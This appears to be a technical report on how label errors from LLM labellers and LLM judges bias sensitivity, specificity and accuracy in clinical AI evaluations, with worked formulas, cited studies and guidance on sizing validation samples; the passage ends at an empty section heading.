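# Reporting measurement uncertainty when large language models label the data in clinical AI evaluations

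## What an LLM-labelled evaluation is and where its uncertainty comes from

Clinical AI systems flag urgent scans, summarise medical records and answer patients' questions. Researchers evaluate such a system by comparing its output with labels they treat as correct. Experts can label the data by hand, but researchers increasingly use a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and write language. The LLM makes labelling mistakes, which distort the score of the system being evaluated.

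### Two common forms

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to detect bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans, and wants to check its accuracy on 10,000 past scans. A radiologist wrote a free-text report on each one. Instead of paying someone to read 10,000 reports, the hospital passes each report to an LLM and asks whether the radiologist found a bleed. The American College of Radiology (ACR) *Assess-AI FAQs* gives a sample instruction of this kind, which asks for the answer "positive" or "negative". Software then counts how often the AI system's result matches the LLM's answer. In this report, the AI system is the *tested system* and the LLM is the *LLM labeller*.

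Radiology organisations already use LLM labels to evaluate imaging AI. In November 2024, the ACR launched Assess-AI, a registry that compares the results of imaging AI with radiology reports from the same sites (ACR, 2024). The radiology group Radiology Partners uses reports read by LLMs to check imaging AI before and after deployment, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. The ACR calls the LLM's labels "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated them and LLMs can hallucinate and be overconfident.

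In the other common form, the tested system writes text and a second LLM, called an *LLM judge*, grades it. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a Mayo Clinic virtual assistant. Physicians found 72.2% of the assistant's responses correct, and the LLM judge found 71.1% correct. These figures are close partly because the judge's errors offset each other. It rejected 50 responses that the physicians had accepted and accepted 35 that they had rejected. If 95% of the assistant's responses were correct, the errors would no longer balance, and a judge with the same error rates would pass only about 90%.

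Researchers accept these errors because expert labelling is slow. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes one project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours annotating 13,290 statements, and another in which an LLM judge took 22 seconds to grade a summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert review remains the standard but cannot keep up with the volume of text that developers generate while building and comparing models.

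### The basic measures

Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients really have a bleed. The *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the condition, is then 10%. If the tested system flags 900 of those 1,000 patients, its *sensitivity* is 90%. If it correctly clears 8,550 of the 9,000 patients without a bleed, its *specificity* is 95%.

Calculating these figures requires knowing which 1,000 patients have a bleed. The labels a study treats as the truth are its *reference standard*. In the hospital's study, the reference standard is the LLM's 10,000 answers, some of which are wrong.

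The LLM therefore has a sensitivity and a specificity of its own. To measure them, the hospital draws 500 reports at random and asks radiologists to label them too. These are the *validation sample* (many papers say "calibration set"). If the radiologists find a bleed in 50 reports and the LLM labels 48 of them positive, its sensitivity is 96%. If it labels 437 of the other 450 negative, its specificity is about 97%.

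A *confidence interval* shows how far a figure might be off because of which cases happened to enter the study. If the labels are right, the method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For 900 bleeds flagged out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 88% to 92%. For 48 out of 50, it is wider, from about 87% to 99%, because 50 cases give much less information.

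### Random and systematic error

The confidence interval accounts for random error. A different sample of 10,000 patients would include a few more or a few fewer bleeds that the tested system misses, so the figure would shift slightly. Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the random error.

Systematic error shifts the result in the same direction each time, so adding cases does not remove it. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) report an example in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. They prompted LLMs about "intracranial" haemorrhage without further anatomical detail, and the LLMs often misclassified swelling or haematomas of the scalp as bleeding inside the skull. A larger set of reports would contain more scalp haematomas for the LLMs to misclassify.

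In the hospital's study, an LLM with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97% labels 960 of the true bleeds as positive, along with 270 patients who have no bleed. The tested system correctly clears most of those 270, and the study counts each patient it clears as a missed bleed. If the LLM's mistakes are unrelated to the tested system's, the measured sensitivity is about 71%, with an ordinary 95% interval of 69% to 74%, although the true sensitivity is 90%. The 71% is an *uncorrected result*, a figure calculated as if the LLM's labels were true. With 100,000 scans instead of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 70.5% and 72.1%, still centred on about 71%. A reader who takes the narrower interval as a sign of a better study will be more confident in the wrong number.

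The same thing happens with real data. Flanders and colleagues scored one commercial bleed detector on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals, and repeated the calculation with labels from different LLMs. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The detector scored 0.522 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.543) with GPT-4o as the only labeller, and 0.571 (0.552 to 0.591) with a majority vote of nine LLMs. The scans and the detector were the same, but the two intervals do not overlap, so at least one must miss the true value. A reader who saw only one interval would not know that the score changed with the labeller.

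Two evaluations from Emory University are harder to interpret. Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FDA Clearance*, used the LLM Llama 3 8B to label 14,637 head CTs and found that a commercial bleed detector had a sensitivity of 92.2% (91.2% to 93.2%). Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, used GPT-4o to label a set of 48,208 head CTs and found a sensitivity of 81.5%. Both teams compared their results with the same sensitivity (93.6%) and specificity (92.3%) from the product's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so they probably tested the same product. The first team's sensitivity was close to the clearance figure, but the second team concluded from its result that the product performed worse in practice than at clearance.

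The gap of almost eleven points may not come from label error, because the studies covered different sets of scans and may have excluded different cases. Random error is not a plausible explanation, because the intervals were only about two points wide. The second study's team tested its labeller, GPT-4o, on only 100 reports and found a specificity of 97% for bleeding and its subtypes. At that rate, the LLM would have produced roughly 1,400 false positives across the whole set, equal to nearly half of the 3,136 scans counted as bleeds. The real false-positive rate was probably lower, because the tested system agreed with 81.5% of the bleed labels, which would be unlikely if so many were wrong, unless it shared the LLM's mistakes. But 100 reports are too few to confirm this, and the team reported no correction for label error.

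### Measurement uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, uses a broader concept than the confidence interval, called *measurement uncertainty*. The field's standard reference, the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2023), defines it as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. In the hospital's study, the true value is the tested system's sensitivity among that hospital's patients.

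The concept of measurement uncertainty applies readily to LLM-labelled evaluations. JCGM explicitly counts essentially computational processes as measurements, and ISO 15189 already requires medical laboratories to evaluate measurement uncertainty. JCGM also warns against leaving out any source of uncertainty that contributes meaningfully, because the omission can lead to wrong decisions when someone compares a result with a specification. A hospital makes this kind of comparison when it checks its own figure against the manufacturer's.

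When metrologists know of a systematic error, they correct for it and include any remaining doubt about the correction in the uncertainty. Doing this for an LLM labeller requires knowing what kinds of mistakes it makes, which a single accuracy figure may not show. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o filled in 25 to 29 labels for each report on a collarbone, elbow or thumb X-ray. It got 98.6% of the labels right, but only 71% to 86% of reports had every label right, depending on the body part and hospital. It also had trouble with hedged wording such as "possible fracture". Reviewers found uncertain findings in 78 of 745 elbow reports from the team's own hospital, and GPT-4o detected 48.

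Expert labels are also imperfect. Two physicians graded the same 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a benchmark for medical answers, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Radiology reports can also be unclear. Flanders and colleagues reviewed 1,726 reports by hand, mostly ones where the LLMs and the bleed detector disagreed, and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. They excluded these from their check on the LLMs, which removed some of the hardest cases. Even when a report is clear and the LLM reads it perfectly, the label will repeat any mistake the radiologist made.

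The table lists the main sources of uncertainty in an LLM-labelled evaluation.

| Source | Example | Does an ordinary confidence interval include it? | What reduces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of test cases | Another 10,000 patients would give a slightly different sensitivity | Yes | More test cases |
| The LLM's label errors | The LLM reads a scalp haematoma as a bleed inside the skull | No | A better LLM or prompt, or a correction based on measured error rates |
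| Limited knowledge of those errors | In the hospital's validation sample, 437 correct answers out of 450 fit a specificity anywhere from 95% to 98% | No | A larger validation sample |
| Prompt and run variation | The same report receives a different label after a change of wording, or on a second run | No | Fixed settings and repeated runs; testing several prompts shows its size |
| Expert disagreement | Two physicians reach a kappa of 0.51 in *JHealthBench-L* | No | More experts per case, clearer labelling rules, a procedure for settling disputes |

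Uncertainty about the LLM's error rates can affect the results more than it seems to. Among the hospital's 9,000 patients without a bleed, a specificity of 98% would produce 180 false positives, and a specificity of 95% would produce 450. The validation sample of 500 reports is consistent with both specificities. An *uncertainty range*, a confidence interval that also allows for doubt about the LLM's errors, would have to cover both.

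### Who relies on the result

People make decisions based on the published figure without seeing the labels. Pakull and colleagues warn that clinicians, developers and the hospital bodies that select models may choose an unfit one because of an LLM judge's errors. In their test on German clinical texts, replacing the expert panel with LLM judges changed the winner in 41.7% of head-to-head comparisons.

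An overestimated sensitivity gives clinicians a reason to trust negative results too much and look less carefully at scans, while an underestimate encourages them to disregard a useful tool. Purchasers can likewise buy a system that misses bleeds or reject one that works. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals validate AI on local data, adjust its decision threshold when needed and keep monitoring it. If a hospital adjusts the threshold after purchase because of a falsely low sensitivity, it will get more false alarms, even though there may have been no problem to fix.

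Regulators could leave a failing product on the market if its monitoring figures are too high, or demand changes to a sound one if they are too low. When systematic reviewers pool studies, they usually give more weight to those with narrow confidence intervals, and LLM labelling makes it cheap to produce very large studies with very narrow intervals. A few such studies with the same bias could dominate the pooled estimate and make a whole class of products look better or worse than it is.

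After simulating how label errors affect diagnostic scores, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues recommended in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (June 2025) that studies disclose the error they expect from LLM labels. They argued that reporting this error or an uncertainty range would help downstream users avoid conclusions that are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

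## Working out how label errors change the reported result

In the hospital's study, the LLM's errors make a true sensitivity of 90% look like 71%. A short formula predicts this distortion from the prevalence and the error rates of the LLM and the tested system. It also shows whether the LLM's false positives or false negatives distort the result more, since their effects are rarely equal.

### Sensitivity and specificity

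The formula is easiest to derive by counting scans. Suppose a study includes 20,000 head CTs, of which 2,000 (10%) show a bleed, and that the tested system and the LLM each have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose also that they make *independent errors*, meaning that among patients with the same true status, the tested system is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the LLM mislabeled the patient.

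| True status | LLM's label | Scans | Tested system flags | Tested system clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | Positive | 1,900 | 1,805 | 95 |
| No bleed | Positive | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Bleed | Negative | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| No bleed | Negative | 17,100 | 855 | 16,245 |

The researchers have only the LLM's labels, so they count 2,800 bleeds. The tested system flags 1,850 of these scans, which gives an observed sensitivity of 66.1%. The other 950 count as misses, although the system correctly cleared 855 of them because those patients had no bleed. The researchers also count 17,200 scans without a bleed. The tested system clears 16,250 of them, for an observed specificity of 94.5%. The observed specificity is therefore almost right, but the observed sensitivity is 29 percentage points too low.

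To turn this into a formula, let π be the prevalence, Se and Sp the tested system's sensitivity and specificity, and SeL and SpL the LLM's. Then:

observed sensitivity = (π·Se·SeL + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpL)) / (π·SeL + (1 − π)(1 − SpL))

observed specificity = ((1 − π)·Sp·SpL + π(1 − Se)(1 − SeL)) / ((1 − π)·SpL + π(1 − SeL))

In the formula for sensitivity, the denominator is the share of all scans that the LLM labels positive, correctly or not. The numerator is the share that the LLM labels positive and the tested system also flags. Multiplying the two systems' rates, as in Se·SeL, is valid only if the systems' errors are independent.

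These formulas are older than LLMs. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived them for any diagnostic test compared with an imperfect reference standard, and found that they matched earlier work by the statisticians Gart and Buck. A study of a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies prompted Sherwin's work. The study's reference standard, a set of clinical criteria, had a sensitivity of only 83% and a specificity of 95%, which left the scan's true accuracy uncertain.

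A rearrangement makes the formula for sensitivity easier to interpret. Let P be the share of the LLM's positive labels that are correct. In the example, P is 1,900 out of 2,800, or 67.9%. Then:

observed sensitivity = P·Se + (1 − P)(1 − Sp)

The observed sensitivity is a weighted average of how often the tested system flags patients who have a bleed (95%) and how often it flags patients who do not (5%). Each false positive from the LLM shifts weight from the first rate to the second. Together, these errors lower the observed sensitivity by (1 − P) × (Se + Sp − 1). The second factor is *Youden's J*, a summary of accuracy that is 0 for an uninformative test and 1 for a perfect one.

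A tested system that does better than chance has a J above 0, so if errors are independent, its observed sensitivity cannot exceed its true sensitivity except through random error. The same argument applies to specificity, with the LLM's negative labels in place of its positive ones.

The shortfall also grows with the tested system's J, so the best systems lose the most points. With the same LLM and prevalence, a perfect system would appear to have a sensitivity of 67.9% and a system with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would appear to have 64.3%, which shrinks a ten-point difference in sensitivity to 3.6 points.

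Researchers can work out a test's true accuracy from its observed accuracy only if they know the reference standard's error rates. In Sherwin's example of 110 patients, a test has an observed sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's true figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference standard's figures are 75% and 90%, the test's true figures are 85% and 100%. Researchers can recover these true values by running the formulas in reverse, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares established methods for doing so.

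### The effect of prevalence

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that sensitivity and specificity can vary with how common the condition is when the reference standard contains errors. Textbooks usually present them as properties of a test that do not depend on prevalence. The next table repeats the calculation at other prevalences, with the sensitivity and specificity of both the tested system and the LLM still at 95%.

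| Prevalence | Share of the LLM's positive labels that are correct | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.1% | 19.5% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 94.5% | 66.1% |

When a condition is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives, because most patients don't have the condition. At a prevalence of 1%, 20,000 scans include 200 bleeds. The LLM correctly labels 190 of them but adds 990 false positives, so most of the scans it labels as bleeds don't show one. At a prevalence of 90%, about a third of the patients the LLM labels negative are missed cases, and the tested system appears to raise false alarms when it correctly flags them.

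For a rare condition, the LLM's specificity therefore matters far more than its sensitivity. If the LLM's specificity in the running example drops from 95% to 90%, the tested system's observed sensitivity falls from 66% to 51%. If the LLM's sensitivity drops by the same five points instead, the observed sensitivity falls only to 65%.

Health records on gestational diabetes show the same imbalance in real data. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compared the diagnoses in 37,651 records with validated diagnoses, which showed a prevalence of about 10%. The labels came from the records, not an LLM, but the arithmetic is the same. The records missed 14.3% of true cases and wrongly showed the diagnosis in only 2.3% of the other patients. There were still more false positives (771) than false negatives (564), because many more patients did not have the condition. Measured against these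 labels, a model that predicted every patient's true diagnosis would appear to have a sensitivity of 81%.

The researchers also deliberately added errors to the test labels and scored a prediction model against them. Extra false positives sharply reduced the model's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. False negatives on their own had less effect. But the extra false positives raised the model's average precision, another common summary of ranking, probably because average precision tends to rise with the share of cases labelled positive, even for a model that guesses at random. So whether label errors raise or lower the reported score can depend on the metric as well as on the labels.

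An LLM's validation results may not show how prevalence affects the accuracy of its positive labels. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* checked GPT-4o's labels against expert annotations on 210 reports and found a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 96.4%. Of the reports that GPT-4o labelled as showing disease, 97.4% did. Together, these figures imply that about 60% of the 210 reports showed disease. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 10%, only about 74% of the positive labels would be correct. If a tested system had a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, its sensitivity measured against GPT-4o's labels would be about 93% at 60% prevalence and 71% at 10%.

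### Simulated evaluations

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues studied these effects by simulation. They generated 10,000 synthetic cases at several prevalences and gave each case a true status. They varied the LLM's sensitivity and specificity separately between 90% and 100%. They also simulated the systems being tested, with sensitivity and specificity in the same range, and scored each one against the LLM's labels. For every combination they ran 5,000 Monte Carlo trials, drawing the errors at random each time to show how much the result varies by chance.

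The simulated scores were consistently too low. At low prevalence, small drops in the LLM's specificity caused large underestimates of the tested system's sensitivity. At prevalences of 70% and 90%, the observed sensitivity stayed high, but the observed specificity depended heavily on the LLM's sensitivity.

Chance variation is small compared with the shift caused by label errors. In the running example with 10,000 cases, about 95% of trials would give an observed sensitivity between roughly 64% and 69%, and almost none would come near the true sensitivity of 95%.

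The team recommends adjusting the prompt to the expected prevalence, favouring specificity for rare findings and sensitivity for common ones. Judging by the formula, this can help a great deal. Suppose a stricter prompt in the running example raises the LLM's specificity from 95% to 99% but lowers its sensitivity from 95% to 85%. The tested system's observed sensitivity then rises from 66% to 86%, while its observed specificity drops by only one point, to 93.5%. Observed sensitivity is still nine points below the true value, so a better prompt reduces the need for a correction but does not remove it.

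In the abstract of the June 2025 version of their paper, Chavoshi and colleagues write that at 10% prevalence, an LLM with 95% specificity gives a perfect system an observed sensitivity of about 53%. The formula gives 69% if the LLM also finds every true positive. In 10,000 cases, the LLM would label 1,450 as positive (1,000 correctly and 450 falsely), and the perfect system would flag only the 1,000. The 53% figure corresponds to a specificity of 90%, which produces 900 false positives (1,000 out of 1,900). The effect is large either way, but anyone who applies the abstract's figure to a labeller with 95% specificity will expect a shortfall of 47 percentage points instead of 31. A later version may have corrected this.

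### The best-case and worst-case range

Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated the highest and lowest scores a tested system could receive, depending on how much its mistakes overlap with the LLM's. If the system has a sensitivity of 95%, the LLM has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the prevalence is 10%, the system's measured sensitivity could range from 63% to 100%.

The two ends of the range come from counts. Among 10,000 cases, the LLM labels 900 of the 1,000 truly positive cases as positive, along with 450 negative cases, for 1,350 positive labels. Suppose the tested system misses 50 of the truly positive cases and raises 450 false alarms.

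- In the worst case, all 50 misses fall among the LLM's 900 correct labels, and none of the false alarms falls on a case that the LLM mislabelled. The system then flags 850 of the 1,350, or 63%.
- In the best case, the system flags all 900, and its 450 false alarms fall on exactly the 450 cases that the LLM wrongly labelled positive. It then flags all 1,350, or 100%.

"Best" here means best for the score. The tested system makes 500 mistakes in both cases, and its true sensitivity is 95% throughout.

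If the errors are independent, the formula gives 65%, very close to the bottom of the range, which explains why the simulated results clustered there. Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that underestimation is "not just possible, but likely" under realistic label errors. That conclusion depends on independence, because their simulated trials drew the LLM's errors and the tested system's errors separately. They list this as a limitation.

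They also describe the effects as most pronounced in weaker systems. This is true of the width of the range, which is zero for a perfect system because it makes no mistakes that could coincide with the LLM's. But the average shortfall under independent errors is largest for the best systems.

A figure caption in the June 2025 version appears to contain another error. It gives best-case values of 81.6% for sensitivity and 95.2% for specificity, but the paper's definition gives 91.2% and 89.4%. Both pairs of values can be reproduced with a prevalence of 30%, an LLM with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and a tested system with 80% for both. In 1,000 such cases, the LLM labels 340 positive, the tested system flags 380, and at most 310 cases can be in both groups. Dividing 310 by the LLM's 340 gives the observed sensitivity of 91.2%. Dividing 310 by the tested system's 380 gives 81.6%, which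 is not sensitivity but the share of flagged cases that the LLM also labels positive. The caption's value for specificity is consistent with the same error.

The range covers the scores a study might report for a known true sensitivity. But researchers usually have the reported score and want bounds on the true sensitivity, which takes a different calculation.

### When the LLM and the tested system make the same mistakes

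A worked example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how shared errors can make a test look better than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have typhoid. The reference test detects only 100 of them and gives no false positives. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, so it detects 160 of the 200.

If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 80 of the 100 patients whom the reference test identified, so its observed sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. But both tests may find the easy cases and miss the hard ones. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 in patients with typhoid, the new test finds 96 of those 100 patients but only 64 of the 100 whom the reference test missed. Its observed sensitivity is then 96%, although it still misses one in five patients with typhoid.

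In the bleed study, most of the LLM's errors are false positives, so shared false positives matter most. The next table uses the same 20,000 scans, where the LLM and the tested system each wrongly mark 900 bleed-free patients as having a bleed. Only the number of patients whom both get wrong changes from row to row, while the true sensitivity and specificity stay at 95%.

| LLM false positives that the tested system also flags | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity |
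|---|---|---|
| 45 of 900 (independent errors) | 66.1% | 94.5% |
| 450 of 900 | 80.5% | 96.8% |
| 900 of 900 | 96.6% | 99.4% |

When the labelling model and the tested system make the same errors, both measured sensitivity and measured specificity rise, but sensitivity starts so low that a moderate overlap only brings it closer to the true value. With 450 shared false positives, the same study understates sensitivity by 14 points and overstates specificity by almost two points. If the two made exactly the same errors, including missing the same 100 bleeds, the tested system would score 100% on both measures while being wrong about 1,000 patients.

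Foody also shows that an imperfect reference standard can give a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure that Flanders and colleagues used for their bleed detector. This requires the classifier and the reference standard to be wrong about the same cases. A classifier that guesses flags the same share of patients whatever their true status, so if the errors were independent, its flags would be unrelated to the labels and its coefficient would stay at about 0.

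An LLM labeller's errors may not be independent of an imaging system's errors, even though the LLM reads a radiologist's report and the imaging system analyses pixels. Sherwin considers independence a reasonable assumption when the reference standard and the test work by different mechanisms, as these two seem to, but both may have trouble with the same patients. A faint bleed, for example, is easy for the imaging system to miss, and it may also lead the radiologist to write a hedged sentence of the kind that GPT-4o often misread in the study by Kreutzer and colleagues.

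Differences in definition can have the same effect. The chest X-ray team reviewed the disagreements between GPT-4o and the team's expert and found that the expert had disregarded clinically insignificant abnormalities. An imaging system that flags minor abnormalities would agree with GPT-4o in such cases, and both would be wrong by the expert's standard. The formulas for independent errors would then overestimate the shortfall.

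### Scores from an LLM judge

When an LLM judge grades a tested system's answers, the result is usually a single score, the share of answers that the judge accepts as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the judge's errors change this score. The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects.

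Let θ be the tested system's true accuracy. The judge accepts some of the correct answers, which contribute θ × sensitivity to the score. It also wrongly accepts some of the incorrect answers, which contribute (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Adding the two and collecting the terms gives:

expected score = J·θ + (1 − specificity)

J now refers to the judge's Youden's J. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, J is 0.6. A system that gets every answer wrong scores 30%, because the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers, and a system that gets every answer right scores 90%. Between these limits, each extra percentage point of true accuracy adds only 0.6 percentage points to the score.

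Unlike the observed sensitivity under independent errors, this score can be too high as well as too low. Consider 1,000 answers and the same judge:

| Correct answers | Correct answers the judge rejects | Incorrect answers the judge accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 150 | 60% |
| 750 | 75 | 75 | 75% |
| 950 | 95 | 15 | 87% |

At a true accuracy of 75%, the judge's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out. The score is too high below that point, because there are more incorrect answers for the judge to accept, and too low above it, because there are more correct answers to reject. For any imperfect judge, the errors cancel at a true accuracy of (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)). This point is high for a judge that is too lenient, which therefore overrates most systems, and low for one that is too strict, which underrates most systems.

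The Mayo Clinic judge's errors nearly cancelled out for the same reason. The counts from Collaco and colleagues imply a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 90%. At those rates, the errors would cancel exactly at a true accuracy of 65%, not far below the virtual assistant's 72.2%. The same judge would have scored an assistant with a true accuracy of 40% too high, at about 44%.

An ordinary confidence interval does not reflect the bias that labeling errors introduce. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity labeling 1,000 answers, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few levels, the ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy. At a true accuracy of 50%, for example, the expected score is 60%, and the interval extends only about three points to either side.

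Lee and colleagues also tested real data. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. The uncorrected win rates from its judgments were biased for all six models they examined.

Only the judge's mistakes enter into the formula for judges, so it does not require independent errors. It requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the answers being judged. Lee and colleagues note that the length or style of an answer may influence a judge. If a judge is more lenient with long, fluent answers, its specificity will be lower for a system that writes them, and error rates measured on another system's answers will give the wrong prediction.

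The distortion can be especially large when the judge looks for something rare. Suppose a judge searches a clinical chatbot's answers for advice that could harm a patient, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 1% of the answers are harmful, the formula gives an expected rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true figure. If a new version of the chatbot halves the true rate to 0.5%, the expected rate falls only to about 5.5%.

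## Measuring the LLM's own error rates

All of these calculations need the LLM's sensitivity and specificity on the cases in the study. The design and size of the validation sample determine how accurate those two figures are.

### Building the validation sample

Measuring the LLM's error rates starts with a written definition of the label that settles borderline cases. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether hospital admission notes showed that a patient had lived in a long-term care facility during the previous year. In 1,017 notes from the University of Maryland Medical System, the LLM gave 21 false positives. Six involved retirement homes or independent living for older people, which the prompt did not mention. In three others, the note only recommended a facility for the future.

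The definition should also cover cases where the LLM gives no usable answer. A safety filter blocked three of the Maryland notes because they mentioned violence or self-harm, and the team left them out. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation* (Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as wrong if the LLM wrote a long explanation instead of "yes" or "no", even though the explanation was usually correct. Either rule can work if the researchers also apply it to the full evaluation.

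The researchers then randomly sample cases from the evaluation data that the LLM labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, treats random selection as mandatory, because methods that correct for the LLM's errors assume that the expert-labelled cases represent the rest. A sample of unusually clear reports, or of reports on which the LLM and the tested system disagree, gives error rates for only those kinds of reports.

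Experts should label the cases without seeing the LLM's answers, because people tend to accept a plausible answer when they are shown one. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) gave physician reviewers a web page that showed only the admission note and a menu of symptoms. In the X-ray study by Kreutzer and colleagues, however, a medical student checked GPT-4o's labels against the reports and corrected them, so the reported accuracy of 98.6% may be somewhat too high.

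Rechecking only the disagreements also favours the LLM, because it can remove errors wrongly counted against the LLM but cannot find errors that the LLM and the reviewers both made. When Goodman and colleagues ran a revised prompt on 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins Hospital, they counted 41 false positives and three false negatives. A second look showed that the human reviewers had been wrong in 35 of the 41 false positives and two of the three false negatives. Correcting those labels would raise the LLM's specificity from 96% to 99% and the share of its positive labels that are correct from 52% to 93%. The team kept the original figures because it had not reread the notes on which the reviewers and the LLM agreed. A fairer check would also include a random sample of those notes.

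The validation cases must be separate from the cases used to write the prompt. If researchers adjust the prompt after seeing the LLM's mistakes and then test it on the same cases, the measured error rate will be too low. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until the result looks significant. Collaco and colleagues avoided the problem by refining their judge's prompt on 132 questions that physicians made up, then leaving it unchanged for the 1,285 real exchanges.

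Finally, researchers should run the tested system on the validation cases, keep its output, and count how often the LLM and the system are wrong about the same patient. This count is the only direct check on the assumption that their errors are independent. In the hospital's validation sample of 500 reports, the LLM wrongly labelled 13 patients as having a bleed. If errors are independent, a system with 95% specificity should flag about one of those 13 at most. If it flagged six, the errors would clearly not be independent.

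### How many cases are enough

An LLM that makes no errors in a validation sample may still make some on other data. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After *n* operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to labelling errors, so if an LLM makes no errors on 300 true negatives, the upper limit for its false-positive rate is about 1%.

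At a prevalence of 1%, even that rate would make half of the LLM's positive labels wrong. A tested system with 95% sensitivity and specificity would then appear to have a sensitivity of about 50%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because a random sample contains few positives. At a prevalence of 10%, a random sample of 300 cases contains about 30 positives. If the LLM labels 28 of them correctly, its measured sensitivity is 93%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 98%.

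A standard formula, which *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* attributes to Buderer, gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin of error, *d*:

positives needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / *d*²

Dividing the required number of positives by the prevalence gives the total number of randomly sampled cases needed. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* gives an example in which measuring a sensitivity of 95% to within five percentage points takes 73 positives, or 365 patients at a prevalence of 20%. The formula for specificity replaces sensitivity with specificity and divides by the share of cases without the condition. The larger of the two totals is the sample size.

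The next table applies the formula to an LLM labeller. It uses a narrower margin for specificity, which matters more when the condition is rare.

| Prevalence | Random cases to measure a sensitivity of 95% within 5 points | Random cases to measure a specificity of 97% within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 146 | 2,236 |
| 20% | 365 | 1,398 |
| 10% | 730 | 1,243 |
| 1% | 7,300 | 1,130 |

The formula is unreliable when the sample is small or the expected value is close to 100%. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives tables based on exact confidence intervals, arranged by prevalence and interval width.

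For LLM judges, Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system or condition, and his software gives no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. These are minimums for a stable correction, and so few labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's own error rates. If 72% of an assistant's answers are correct, as at the Mayo Clinic, a sample of 30 includes only about eight incorrect answers for estimating the judge's specificity.

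Researchers who plan to combine expert and LLM labels in a corrected result can estimate how many expert labels they need with pppower, a free R package and online calculator described in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026). They enter the prevalence and the LLM's expected sensitivity and specificity, using estimates from a pilot or a range of plausible values. As a rule of thumb, the LLM's labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by a fraction equal to R², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels.

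By that rule, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity reduces the number of expert labels needed by about 61% when the feature being labeled is present in 10% of answers. When the feature is present in only 1%, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that rarely gives harmful advice, the reduction is only about 14%. Arawjo advises against using a judge at all when R² is below 0.2.

### Sampling extra positives

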